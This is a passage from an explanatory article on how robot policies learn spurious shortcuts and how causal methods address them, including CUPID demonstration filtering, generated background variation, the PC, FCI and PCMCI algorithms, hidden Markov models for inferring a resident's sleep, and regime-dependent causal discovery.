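The researchers turned this finding into a correction that needs no retraining. The model produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. At each step, the correction replaces the usual adjustment v with:

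v + a × (effect of the image route) − b × (effect of the direct route)

Each route's effect is the difference between v and the adjustment the model would make if that route were cut. When b is 1 and a is positive, the formula strengthens the image route and removes the effect of the direct route. In the full test with moved objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, but the robot still failed in most attempts.

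### The book and the background

Another approach is to find and remove the demonstrations that taught the wrong rule. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the trained policy.

In one experiment, a real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull the target out vertically; otherwise it could pull horizontally. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. The tests always used the white background, which had appeared mostly with horizontal pulls. The policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 trials.

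A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish moments in successful trials from those in failed ones, then discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which the policy should have responded to. Every trial had a white background, so the background could not distinguish success from failure, but the stacked book could.

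CUPID asks how the policy would have behaved if a demonstration had counted for slightly more in training. The calculation has three parts:

1. Estimate how giving a demonstration more weight would change the network's internal settings.
2. Estimate how that change would affect the probability of each action the robot took in its trials.
3. Add up these effects, counting them as positive in successful trials and negative in failed ones.

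For one step of a demonstration, with situation s and action a, and one step of a trial, with situation s′ and action a′, the influence is:

influence = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The last factor is the slope of the training error ℓ on the demonstrated step. H describes how the total training error curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists a change. Together with the minus sign, these two give the change in the settings. The remaining factor converts it into a change in the log-probability of the trial's action. The demonstration's score is then:

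score = average over trials of (R / T) × sum of influences

R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps in a trial. Suppose that, after dividing by T, a horizontal pull in front of the white background has a total influence of 3 on the actions in each of two failed trials and 2 on those in one successful trial. Its score is (2 − 3 − 3) / 3 ≈ −1.3, which marks it for removal. A vertical pull in front of the white background would tend to make the failed actions less likely, so it would score well.

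After CUPID filtered the demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25 trials, compared with 11 for the original. Two methods that also consider demonstration quality brought almost no improvement: DemInf, which favours varied but predictable demonstrations, and a version of CUPID with an added quality score. Both favoured the horizontal pulls because those movements were more uniform.

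CUPID worked without anyone naming the background as the problem, but it needed trials in which the background misled the policy. If the tests had paired colours and movements as the demonstrations did, the same horizontal pulls would have contributed to successes and scored well. Filtering also works only if the demonstrations include some exceptions. If every white-background demonstration had shown a horizontal pull, there would have been no vertical ones to keep.

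The bookshelf policy was small and trained for a single task. In two other tasks, however, Agia and colleagues found that fine-tuning π0 on demonstrations selected for such small policies also improved its performance. In one of these tasks, robots moved a bin by sliding or lifting it, and sliding failed once the researchers shifted the weight inside. Pre-training on a large pool of data had not stopped π0 from learning the unreliable method.

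### Replacing the background

If the demonstrations contain too few exceptions, a program can generate some. Tong and colleagues edit the first image of a recorded demonstration to show, for example, a new background or new lighting. A video generator then produces the rest of the recording with the same changes for all the robot's cameras. It follows the outlines of objects in the original video, so the recorded movements should still fit the new images. The same movement then appears with many backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts it.

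Generated videos also contain errors, so adding more of them doesn't always help. Training π0 on one mixture took about 50 hours on eight high-end processors, so trying every mixture would take a lot of computing time. Tong and colleagues therefore choose the mixture before training. An existing image network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a program finds the direction in which these lists vary most. It then divides the size of their average along that direction by their spread. The researchers call the result the signal-to-noise ratio and favour the mixture with the highest one.

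They checked the choice with a robustness score, which rises when a policy predicts recorded movements better in unfamiliar scenes and falls when it predicts them worse in familiar ones.

| Real to generated recordings | Signal-to-noise ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 100:100 | 0.217 | 56.4 |
| 100:200 | 0.164 | 60.3 |
| 100:300 | 0.010 | 36.6 |
| 100:400 | 0.059 | 53.9 |
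| 100:500 | 0.145 | 41.5 |

The method picked the 100:100 mixture, which was close to the best, and gave the worst of the five mixtures the lowest ratio. Otherwise, the ratio is only loosely related to robustness. The 100:400 mixture had a much lower ratio than 100:500 but a better robustness score, and the correlation between the two measures across all six rows is only about 0.14.

The results on real robots were much stronger. The table shows the percentage of 20 trials that succeeded, first with only real recordings and then with the chosen mixture.

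| Policy and task | Familiar scene | New lighting | Extra objects | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40 → 70 | 35 → 70 | 30 → 65 | 5 → 85 | 5 → 85 |
| π0, folding clothes | 60 → 80 | 50 → 80 | 45 → 75 | 10 → 85 | 10 → 85 |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 85 | 0 → 85 |

These robot trials show that the generated videos helped, but not that the choice of ratio did, because they include no other mixture.

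### Does variety make causal models unnecessary?

The best argument for relying on varied data is that it works without a causal graph, which would be very hard to write down or search for if it had to cover everything in a camera image. If the background varies independently of the task, it carries no information about what to do, so ordinary training should not teach the policy to rely on it. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. One extra object was enough to remove π0's dependence on the viewpoint.

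But somebody has to decide what to vary, and that decision draws on causal knowledge. Xing and colleagues first divide features into those that should affect the action and those that should not. They recommend varying the features of interest while keeping less important ones fixed, and note that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics collected controlled data this way instead of relying on the open pool. Setting the background independently of the task is an intervention. The policy doesn't need a causal graph because the person collecting the data has used one, at least informally.

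That person can overlook a feature. A company could film vacuuming in a thousand homes, with different floors, lamps and cameras, and still teach the noon rule if everyone in those homes worked days. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which correlations policies exploit in a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, so there is no complete list of features to vary. Training that helps with one change also may not help much with another. The training that greatly improved success with moved cameras raised success from a new starting pose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. Fei and colleagues found that two changes together reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success by more than their separate effects would suggest, so varying features one at a time may not be enough.

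Some newer methods don't require anyone to list every accidental feature in advance, but each still relies on a general assumption about what should matter. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes hiding the parts of the image that don't stand out as important. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains the policy to predict what will happen next while suppressing irrelevant features of the scene. Gerigk and colleagues add a small classifier that predicts the task from the images, and train the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail, so that the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the images. They report that this often eliminates the shortcut. Their method assumes that the instruction should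 determine the task and the view should not. That is reasonable for a robot following orders, but it would be wrong for one that has to notice for itself that the floor is dirty or that somebody is asleep.

None of these studies compares varied data with an explicit causal graph on the same tasks. The closest comparison is the red-cube experiment described earlier. The better approach there depended on how the training scenes varied, but the experiment used a single simulated task and a fairly small policy.

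## Can a robot work out causes by watching?

In most of the examples so far, a person supplied the causal knowledge by drawing the graph or choosing what to vary. A robot can sometimes infer part of a causal graph from its own records, if they include the right variables and those variables vary in informative ways. Programs that do this have existed since around 1990, and roboticists have applied them to data about people walking through warehouses and corridors.

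### Four variables and six possible links

One of the best-known of these programs is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. For example, a robot in a home might note four things on each of 400 days: whether the resident worked the night before, whether the neighbours had a party that night, whether she was in bed at noon, and whether she cooked lunch.

| Worked last night | Neighbours' party | Days | Days in bed at noon |
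|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100 | 10 |
| yes | no | 100 | 70 |
| no | yes | 100 | 30 |
| yes | yes | 100 | 90 |

She cooks lunch on 10 per cent of the days when she is in bed at noon and on 70 per cent of the other days, regardless of why she is in bed or up.

The program starts with links between all six pairs of variables and no arrows. Castri, Mghames and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Causal Discovery from Robot Sensor Data in Dynamic Scenarios*, outline its steps, which work like this in the example:

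1. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. The neighbours had a party on half of the nights she worked and half of the nights she didn't, so the link between work and party goes.
2. Remove any link that one other variable explains away. She cooked lunch on 22 per cent of days after a night's work and on 58 per cent of other days. But if we look only at days when she was in bed, the figure is 10 per cent either way, and on the remaining days it is 70 per cent either way. The link between work and lunch goes, and so does the one between party and lunch.
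3. Try again with two other variables at a time. This removes nothing here.
4. Look for arrows that meet. Work and party are both linked to being in bed but not to each other, and they were independent before the program took being in bed into account. This fits only if both arrows point to being in bed.
5. Orient any other links that now have only one possible direction. If an arrow ran from lunch to being in bed, work and lunch would be independent, as work and party are. They aren't, so the arrow runs from being in bed to lunch.

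The program has recovered the whole graph:

- work → in bed at noon ← party
- in bed at noon → lunch

Without the party, the program would connect work, bed and lunch in a row but could not work out which way either link points. The possible graphs would be Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences, so observations alone could not distinguish them.

PC would do worse in the shift worker's house, even with a sensor that recorded the resident's state. Her balanced timetable hides the shift's influence, so step 1 would remove every link to the shift. PC would keep the links between hour and state and between state and noise, but it could not tell which end of each link was the cause.

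### When the common cause is missing

PC assumes that the record includes every common cause of the variables in it. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) does not. Suppose a robot records whether the day is sunny, whether the bedroom lamp is off, whether the kettle is off and whether the coffee jar is empty. It has no sensor for sleep. The resident uses neither the lamp nor the kettle while she sleeps, so they tend to be off together:

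sunshine → lamp off ← (asleep) → kettle off ← empty jar

In the record, sunshine is related to the lamp but not to the kettle. If the lamp affected the kettle, sunshine would be related to the kettle too. Similarly, the empty jar is related to the kettle but not to the lamp, so the kettle doesn't affect the lamp. Yet the lamp and the kettle remain related whatever else the program takes into account, so they must have a common cause outside the record. FCI marks this with a two-headed arrow.

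The robot would learn that switching off the lamp won't stop anyone from using the kettle. It would also learn that it is missing a variable, but not that this hidden cause is sleep.

FCI gives vaguer answers than PC because it allows for more possibilities. In the party example, it would still show that being in bed affects lunch, but not whether night work keeps the resident in bed or something unrecorded leads to both the night work and the staying in bed. It marks the uncertain end of such a link with a circle.

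### Readings over time

Most robot data are time series, in which each reading follows earlier ones. This order helps show which of two related things is the cause, because an effect can't precede its cause. But time series can also contain misleading correlations. If a room cools during the evening while a robot's battery runs down, the temperature and battery charge will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other.

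PCMCI, developed by the climate researcher Jakob Runge, adapts PC to such data. It treats each variable's value at each recent moment as a separate possible cause. With eight variables and one step back in time, there are 64 possible links, including those from each variable to its own next value. The program works in two stages:

1. For each variable, it uses a form of PC to discard earlier readings that add nothing once the others are known. The remaining readings are the variable's provisional parents.
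2. It then tests each possible link again, taking into account the parents of both variables.

For a link from X, τ steps ago, to Y now, the second stage asks whether:

X(t − τ) is independent of Y(t), given the other parents of Y(t) and the parents of X(t − τ)

A variable's parents usually include its own previous value. Once the program accounts for the previous temperature and battery level, their shared evening decline no longer links them. Like PC, PCMCI assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones, as *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications using Multidata Causal Discovery* (2023) notes. A later version, LPCMCI, drops this assumption, as FCI does.

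### Watching people walk

Luca Castri and his co-authors at the universities of Lincoln and Padua have done much of the work to bring these methods to robots. They began with *Causal Discovery of Dynamic Models for Predicting Human Spatial Interactions* (2022), which applied causal discovery to sensor data on how people move around objects and obstacles.

Their 2023 study used THÖR, a set of recordings of people walking and carrying packages in a room arranged like a warehouse. The study described each walker with eight variables: speed, orientation, turning speed, distance to the goal, angle to the goal, the sequence of goals, distance to the nearest obstacle and risk of collision. PCMCI took 79 minutes and 45 seconds to analyse one walker's data.

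To reduce this, Castri and colleagues added a filter and called the result F-PCMCI. The filter uses transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past reduces uncertainty about another's present. Other variables can distort this measure, so the filter only shortlists variables and links for PCMCI to test. With the filter, the analysis took 17 minutes and 33 seconds.

The filter also improved accuracy on simulated brain signals, for which the researchers knew the true graph, raising the F1 score for the reported links from 0.69 to 0.80. It cut the running time from about 91 minutes to 39, but with only five variables, so neither version is fast enough to run from scratch each time a robot makes a decision.

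Nobody knows the true graph for the walkers, so the researchers tested each discovered graph by giving it to a neural network that predicts movement. The network's average error, measured in standard deviations, was 0.40 without a graph, 0.37 with PCMCI's and 0.36 with F-PCMCI's. This is fairly good evidence that the graphs are useful, but weaker evidence that their arrows are right, since a brake light also improves predictions of braking without causing it. The researchers had also calculated collision risk from the walker's speed and nearby obstacles, so the links from speed and obstacle distance to risk partly recover their own formula. The link from risk back to speed is more informative, because it suggests that people speed up or slow down when they might collide with something.

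The group's next system, ROS-Causal, let a robot collect the data and search for the graph on board. It builds on the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) reports that earlier work in a limited scenario found consistent graphs in simulation and in the real world.

Another of the group's methods, CAnDOIT, extends LPCMCI to data that include interventions. It adds an artificial variable that is zero while the robot only watches and otherwise holds the value an intervention imposes. One graph can then cover both kinds of data, and the interventions help determine the direction of causal links that watching alone leaves ambiguous.

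### From a graph to a route

The 2026 framework plans routes through crowds using a discovered graph of six variables: time slot, place, unexpected obstacles, crowd density, the robot's speed and its battery use. Castri and colleagues recorded an hour of simulated data for each of two scenarios, a conference poster session and a buffet. They then found the graph using a method related to PCMCI that handles several datasets. In the graph, time and place affect crowding, crowding and obstacles affect speed, and speed affects battery use. This matched what the researchers expected, but they had built the simulator, so the result doesn't show that the method would find the right graph from real crowds.

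For the real robot, they kept the graph and re-estimated only its probabilities. Twenty volunteers acted out the two scenarios while the robot recorded them for two minutes each. The researchers estimate that learning everything from real data would have taken about two hours of recording and six minutes of computing. To plan a route, the robot gives each step between neighbouring places a cost:

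cost = distance + 10 × expected crowding + 5 × expected battery use

Each query to the causal model took about 0.12 seconds on a map with 29 places.

With the causal planner, the robot took long detours but reached all 10 places on its route through the poster session and all 9 at the buffet. With a standard shortest-path planner, it reached 3 of 9 at the poster session and 2 of 6 at the buffet before the crowd blocked it. The places were stages of a few short journeys rather than separate trials, so one blockage accounts for all the later failures on a route. In simulation, with 200 trials per method in each scenario, the causal planner also beat both the shortest-path planner and one that keeps a polite distance from people.

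These comparisons show the value of forecasting crowds more than the value of a causal graph. Nothing in the graph affects the time slot, so setting it gives the same forecast as observing it. A table of average crowding by place and time would therefore predict the same crowds. The table would fail as the noon rule does if the organisers moved the poster session, because the session draws the crowd and the time slot is only a proxy for it.

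The graph made more of a difference to the battery forecasts. Obstacles slow the robot and make it use extra power to get around them, so its records of full speed come mostly from clear corridors. Those records are a poor guide to how much power the robot will use at full speed when obstacles are common. The causal forecast corrects for this by weighting clear and obstructed corridors by how often each occurs overall, not by how often each occurs at full speed. In simulation, its error was lower at all five obstacle frequencies tested, from 10 to 50 per cent.

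A different group, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), got more mixed results on a real robot in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* They used a causal model to predict how competent the robot's movements would look to people. When the model predicted that the robot's usual navigation program would look incompetent, the robot instead chose actions to raise the predicted competence. This helped with corners and obstacles but made little difference on simple routes, where the usual program was already close to the best possible. Predicted competence was one of the measures that improved, but the robot was choosing its actions to raise it, so the improvements in path measurements are better evidence.

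### Keeping several graphs

If the data fit several graphs, a robot that picks one may plan with the wrong one. The data on work, bed and lunch fit three graphs in the example without the party, and only one has an arrow from lunch to bed. If the three are equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that cooking lunch for the resident would affect whether she stays in bed. A robot that picked one graph would treat this effect as either certain or impossible.

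*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) applies this idea to a robot's model of its own movement. The system, CADY, predicts the robot's next state from its current state and its commands. A wheeled robot might have three state variables (two coordinates and a heading) and two commands (speed and turning). Adding the three variables of the next state makes eight, which could form about 784 billion graphs without loops. But if arrows can run only from the current state and commands to the next state, there are 15 possible arrows and therefore 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible graphs.

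CADY gives each possible arrow a probability p and treats the arrows as independent. The probability of a graph is then:

P(graph) = product of p for every arrow present × product of (1 − p) for every arrow absent

For example, if three possible arrows have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the graph with only the first two arrows has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers train a network that receives every variable. They then use integrated gradients, a technique that moves the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each contributes to the prediction. A larger contribution gives a higher probability. For each prediction, CADY draws a graph at random and hides the inputs that the graph leaves unconnected. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

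In the most direct test, replacing CADY's distribution of causal graphs with one fixed graph lowered performance by 3.2 per cent when balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.8 per cent when pushing an object with a robot arm. CADY had a larger advantage over PETS, an established method that combines several networks without a causal graph. With noise added to a simulated vehicle's position, CADY completed 85.7 per cent of runs on one route, against 55.7 per cent for PETS. On a steep route, it completed 27 per cent against 2.8 per cent, although in a more detailed test PETS did slightly better on that route at two of the seven noise levels. CADY also has a different and much smaller network than PETS, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of the graphs alone.

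An arrow with a high probability in CADY isn't necessarily causal. Integrated gradients measure what a trained network relies on and, as Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge, were not designed to test for causes. If a network had learned to brake when the dashboard light was on, integrated gradients would give the light a high score. On the pole-balancing task, where the researchers knew the true graph, the estimates were mostly right but gave one real arrow too low a probability.

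### Does a warning light help a robot get through?

A robot that already has a graph can use it to estimate the effect of its own actions from past records. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of a light used to signal that people should make way. They simulated 100 journeys through a T-shaped corridor, 2.5 metres wide, with five pedestrians. In some journeys, four to seven suitcases lay at the junction. When the gap ahead was too narrow, the robot switched on the light with a probability of 65 per cent. A journey succeeded if the robot reached its goal in time.

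| | Successes without light | Successes with light |
|---|---|---|
| No suitcases | 51 of 52 | 19 of 19 |
| Suitcases | 1 of 10 | 5 of 19 |
| All journeys | 52 of 62 (84%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

Taken together, the journeys make the light look harmful, with a success rate 21 percentage points lower. But suitcases both narrow the gap, which makes the robot more likely to use the light, and block the way, which makes it more likely to fail. They are a confounder. The researchers therefore compared journeys with and without the light separately for each condition, then weighted the differences by how often each condition occurred:

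0.71 × 0.02 + 0.29 × 0.16 = +0.06

The corrected estimate is that the light raises the success rate by 6 percentage points. When the researchers also accounted for how crowded the corridor was beforehand, the estimate rose to 11 points.

The correction is sound, but the evidence that the light helps is weak. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the 29 journeys with suitcases, only six of which succeeded. If the light had no effect and those six successes were spread at random, the ten suitcase journeys without the light would include at most one success about 30 per cent of the time.

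The simulation also favoured the light, because every pedestrian who received the signal obeyed it. The robot paused for about five seconds after switching the light on, to let people move, but did not pause when it left the light off. The estimate therefore covers the combined effect of the light and the pause, and some people might have moved on during the pause even without the light.

Baldo and colleagues specified the graph themselves. When they ran a search program on the 100 journeys, it found most of the same links, but they had told it which variables could only be causes and which could only be an effect. The correction also requires a record of the suitcases. The researchers had one because they placed the suitcases, but the simulated robot measured only the gap and could not tell luggage from people. A real robot would need to tell them apart before it could make the same correction.

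### What happens with ordinary home sensors

Home sensors often record too slowly to show how one event leads to another. Suppose a doorbell makes a dog bark one second later, and the bark makes a sleeper stir one second after that. Each event is momentary, and the robot takes a reading every two seconds. If the bell rings during one reading, the dog barks between readings and the sleeper stirs during the next. If the dog barks during a reading, the bell and the stirring both fall between readings. The record therefore links the bell to the stirring but the bark to neither. A robot that relied on this record would wrongly conclude that quietening the dog wouldn't help the sleeper.

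Recording faster can cause a different problem. The THÖR recordings contained 100 readings a second, so consecutive readings were almost identical, and the program would have had to look many steps back to find an effect. Castri and his co-authors thinned the data until one step was enough. Choosing how much to thin the data requires a rough idea of how quickly the causes act.

Feedback loops are also difficult. PC doesn't allow a variable to affect itself through others. PCMCI can handle a loop if each effect takes at least one time step, as it did with the walkers. Their speed affected their risk of collision, which later affected their speed. If both effects happen between two readings, PCMCI can't separate them.

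A loop that works well can hide an effect completely. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees by adding however much warmth the weather requires:

room temperature = outdoor temperature + heating

heating = 20 − outdoor temperature

The room temperature never changes, so in the record it is uncorrelated with the heating. PC would remove the link between them, even though the room would go cold without the heating. This violates faithfulness, as the shift worker's timetable did.

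A robot that tests many possible links will find some that aren't real. With a threshold of 5 per cent, about one in 20 tests will find a link where none exists. If eight variables had no effect on each other, testing the 64 possible links between them would still produce about three false ones. A home with 30 sensors and ten time steps has 9,000 possible links, which could produce about 450 false ones. More days of data wouldn't reduce this number, because the threshold sets the error rate. A stricter threshold would reduce it, but would also discard weak links that are real.

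None of these programs can add a missing variable to the record. Castri and colleagues note that PCMCI and F-PCMCI will both report a false link between two effects if their common cause is not among the starting variables. FCI can sometimes detect that a common cause is missing, but it needs other variables that influence only one of the effects, like the sunshine and the coffee jar. If the robot recorded only the lamp and the kettle, FCI could not determine whether one affected the other or both depended on whether the resident was asleep.

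## How can a robot separate observations that have different hidden causes?

A robot can separate observations with different hidden causes if it has at least one other observation that differs between those causes. Hidden states also tend to last, so the robot can use evidence from one hour to help infer the cause in the next. The result is usually a probability, and from some records the robot cannot separate the causes at all.

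### Asleep or out at noon

In the shift worker's house, the resident is asleep at noon on 8 of the 28 days and out on 20, so the odds of asleep to out are 8 to 20. The microphone reads 1 unit either way and leaves these odds unchanged. Suppose a front door sensor registers a departure on 90 per cent of the days when she is out at noon, and wrongly registers one on 5 per cent of the days when she is asleep. Bayes' rule multiplies each side of the odds by the probability of the sensor's reading:

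- no departure registered: 8 × 0.95 to 20 × 0.10, or 7.6 to 2, so P(asleep) = 7.6 / 9.6 = 0.79
- departure registered: 8 × 0.05 to 20 × 0.90, or 0.4 to 18, so P(asleep) = 0.4 / 18.4 = 0.02

A robot that vacuumed at noon only after a registered departure would wake her 0.4 times in 28 days on average, instead of 8 times. It would clean on 18 of the 20 noons when the house was empty and miss the other 2. Vacuuming after a registered departure is worthwhile unless one waking is worse than 18 / 0.4 = 45 missed cleanings.

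But the odds of 8 to 20 come from hindsight. By noon on day 21, the robot has seen 20 absences at that hour and no sleep. If it took the odds to be 0 to 20, no sensor reading could raise the probability of sleep above zero. A common remedy is to add one imaginary case to each count, which gives 1 to 21. If no departure has been registered, the probability of sleep is then 0.31, which is high enough to justify holding back the cleaner if a waking is worse than about two missed cleanings. This works only if "asleep" is already on the robot's list of possible states.

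### Linking one hour to the next

A hidden Markov model is a standard way to combine readings over time. It consists of two tables. One gives the probability of each reading in each hidden state, and the other gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The resident sleeps for 8 hours at a stretch, so if she is asleep now, the chance that she will still be asleep in an hour is 7/8. Leaving aside the midnight when her shift changes, her timetable gives:

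| State now | Asleep in an hour | Out in an hour | Awake at home in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Out | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Awake at home | 1/8 | 1/8 | 6/8 |

Each hour, the robot uses this table to predict the next state from its previous estimate. It then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the new reading in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

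P(state now | all readings) ∝ P(new reading | state now) × Σ P(state now | state before) P(state before | earlier readings)

Suppose the door sensor has registered no departure by noon, so the probability of sleep is 0.79. The house stays quiet at 13:00 and 14:00, which rules out "awake at home". A bedroom sensor detects movement in 30 per cent of the hours when the resident is asleep and, because of draughts, in 2 per cent of the hours when she is out. If it detects nothing at 13:00, the probability of sleep falls to 0.73, and if it then detects movement at 14:00, the probability rises to 0.98.

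The movement at 14:00 also changes the estimate for noon. If she had been out at noon, she would have had to spend an hour awake at home before going to bed, and the microphone would have picked that up. The probability that she was asleep at noon is therefore also 0.98. This estimate comes too late for the decision at noon, but it lets the robot label that noon as sleep when it learns from its records.

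The model assumes that the readings are independent of one another once the state is known. If a robot checked the door sensor at noon, 13:00 and 14:00 and counted the same missing departure three times, it would put the probability of sleep at 99.7 per cent, though the repeated checks added no information.

If nobody supplies the tables, a program can estimate them from the record using expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the tables, works out the probability of each state at each hour, uses those probabilities as weights to recalculate the tables, and repeats the last two steps. The program numbers the states it finds but doesn't give them names such as "asleep".

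### States that the readings cannot separate

With only the microphone, the model cannot separate sleep from absence. The two states produce the same reading and have matching rows in the table, so after a loud hour followed by a quiet one, each has a probability of 1/2. These probabilities stay equal while the quiet lasts.

A program that has to work out the states from noise alone can't identify the resident's shift from the order and timing of the loud hours either. She moves her sleep by nine hours for the night shift, but each loud period starts and ends only an hour earlier. A robot that already knew both timetables could use that difference to identify the shift.

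A person or a rule must also choose the number of states. A model with an extra state can always fit the record at least as well, so a better fit alone doesn't justify adding one. With a real microphone, a third state might divide the quiet hours by whether the refrigerator was running. That difference in sound would be real, but it wouldn't help the robot decide when to vacuum.

### A different graph for each stretch of time

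A hidden state can also change how variables affect each other. Opening a window cools a room in winter and warms it in a heatwave, so over a year the two effects could cancel out. In regime-dependent causal discovery, a program looks for stretches of time, called regimes, that each have their own causal graph.

Saggioro, de Wiljes and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series*, built such a program around PCMCI, the search method for time series described earlier. It works as follows:

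1. Assign every time step to a regime at random.
2. Find a causal graph for each regime, and fit formulas that predict each variable from its causes.
3. Move each time step to the regime whose formulas predict it best, subject to a limit on the number of switches between regimes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle. Then start again from other random assignments and keep the result that fits best.

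In one test, a variable X adds 0.8 times its value to a second variable Y in one regime and subtracts the same amount in the other. The correlation over the whole record is zero, and PCMCI alone finds no link. An example that ignores the other influences on Y shows how step 3 helps. If X was 2, Y would be 1.6 in the first regime and −1.6 in the second, so a time step where Y is 1.5 clearly belongs to the first. If X was 0.1, the two values would be 0.08 and −0.08, so Y gives almost no information about which regime applies. The limit on switches then keeps that time step in the same regime as its neighbours.

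Saggioro and colleagues tried five kinds of change between two regimes, with 100 artificial records of each kind. Each record had 3,000 time steps, and the regime changed every 70 to 100 steps. They gave the program the correct number of regimes and the correct limit on switches.

| What changed between regimes | Time steps in the right regime (%) | True links found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the main link between X and Y | 97 | 100 |
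| X's effect on Y, from positive to negative | 97 | 99 |
| X's effect on its own next value, from positive to negative | 96 | 98 |
| Delay before X affects Y | 94 | 98 |
| Strength of X's effect on its own next value | 57 | 81 |

The last result is poor because random assignment would get about half the steps right. When only the strength of a link changes, a mixture of the two regimes fits the data nearly as well as the correct division.

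Failures can also be hard to notice. In a test with ten variables, 53 of 70 runs misplaced an average of 0.19 per cent of time steps. The average over all 70 was 11.7 per cent, so the other 17 runs misplaced nearly half on average. Prediction error did not reliably show which runs had failed, so a robot could not have relied on it to discard the bad ones.

The researchers also gave the program monthly data from 1871 to 2016 on rainfall in India and the El Niño Southern Oscillation, a recurring change in conditions over the tropical Pacific. They asked for two regimes and allowed about two switches a year, but did not tell the program the months. In all 13 of the best-fitting runs, the program found that the Pacific affected the rainfall in only one regime. Climate scientists already knew that the effect was strongest from June to September, and that regime included 70 per cent of those months.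 This is encouraging evidence that the program can work on real data, although the researchers chose the settings with the seasons in mind.

### Newer methods and the number of regimes

*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) assigns time steps to regimes by predicting each variable from its Markov blanket, meaning its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. The program therefore has more information to use if it has missed a cause. On 50 artificial records of 600 steps, each with two regimes, the method misplaced 1.27 per cent of steps, or about 8 per record. Saggioro and colleagues' method misplaced 1.26 per cent. The newer method found more accurate graphs, with an F1 score for the links of 0.73 against 0.57, partly because it can detect effects that occur within a single time step. These records were fairly easy to divide because each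 changed regime only once.

Choosing the number of regimes remains a problem. Saggioro and colleagues suggest adding regimes until a measure of fit that penalises complexity stops improving. In their artificial records, the measure stopped improving at the true number. Zan and colleagues tested their method on 2,100 minutes of data from a computer monitoring system, in which an expert had identified one anomaly lasting 100 minutes. The expert's account implies two regimes, normal and abnormal, but three fitted better, with an error of 3.02 compared with 3.56 for two. The third regime lay at the boundary between the other two. It might be a real transition, or the program might have used it for points that fitted neither of the others.

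FANTOM, a method that Rahmani and Frossard (2025) describe in *Flow-Based Non-stationary Temporal Regime Causal Structure Learning*, estimates the number of regimes. It starts with more regimes than it should need and calculates the probability that each time step belongs to each regime. As in the calculation for noon, it multiplies a prior probability by how well the regime explains the reading. FANTOM then removes regimes with too few steps and repeats the process.

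Its results also show that dividing the data correctly doesn't guarantee finding the right causes. In data from a small wind tunnel with 16 variables, FANTOM placed 99.9 per cent of time steps in the right regime, but its F1 score for the causal links was only 38.5 per cent. That was still the highest score of any method tested, including several that were given the correct division in advance.

These methods do not directly fit the shift worker's house. Zan and colleagues assume that at least one variable has a different Markov blanket in each regime, but in the house the arrows are the same on both shifts and only the timetable changes. Their method also needs a minimum amount of data from each regime, and they acknowledge that time steps near a boundary are hard to assign. At noon on day 21, the new shift had started only 12 hours earlier. A program that divided the record correctly a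 week later could improve the robot's future rules, but it would not have prevented the first waking.

### How people divide up what they see

A robot watching a resident faces a similar problem on a scale of seconds. Its camera records continuous movement, and the robot has to work out where one action ends and the next begins, and which actions have an effect. A person coming home might put down groceries, search a bag, turn a key and turn the doorknob before the door opens, but only some of these movements are needed to open it.

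One clue to where an action ends is how predictable each movement is from the one before. Suppose a person performs three actions in random order, sometimes repeating one, and each consists of three movements in a fixed order. Within an action, the next movement is certain. At the end of an action, any of the three actions could follow, so the chance of predicting the next movement correctly drops to 1/3. These drops mark the boundaries between actions. Infants and adults use a similar clue to find words in continuous speech.

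Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, tested how adults combine this clue with visible effects. Their four experiments had these results:

- People could divide a stream of movements into actions using only how often the movements occurred together.
- They regarded the resulting actions as coherent and meaningful, and as likely causes of effects.
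- They could pick out the part of a longer sequence that produced an effect. They also found such sequences more coherent than others with the same statistical pattern.
- When the statistical pattern and the effects suggested different boundaries, both influenced how people divided the stream and what they took to be the cause.

The researchers compared these judgements with a Bayesian model, adapted from an earlier model of how learners find words. It considers many ways of dividing the stream, together with possible causes of the effect:

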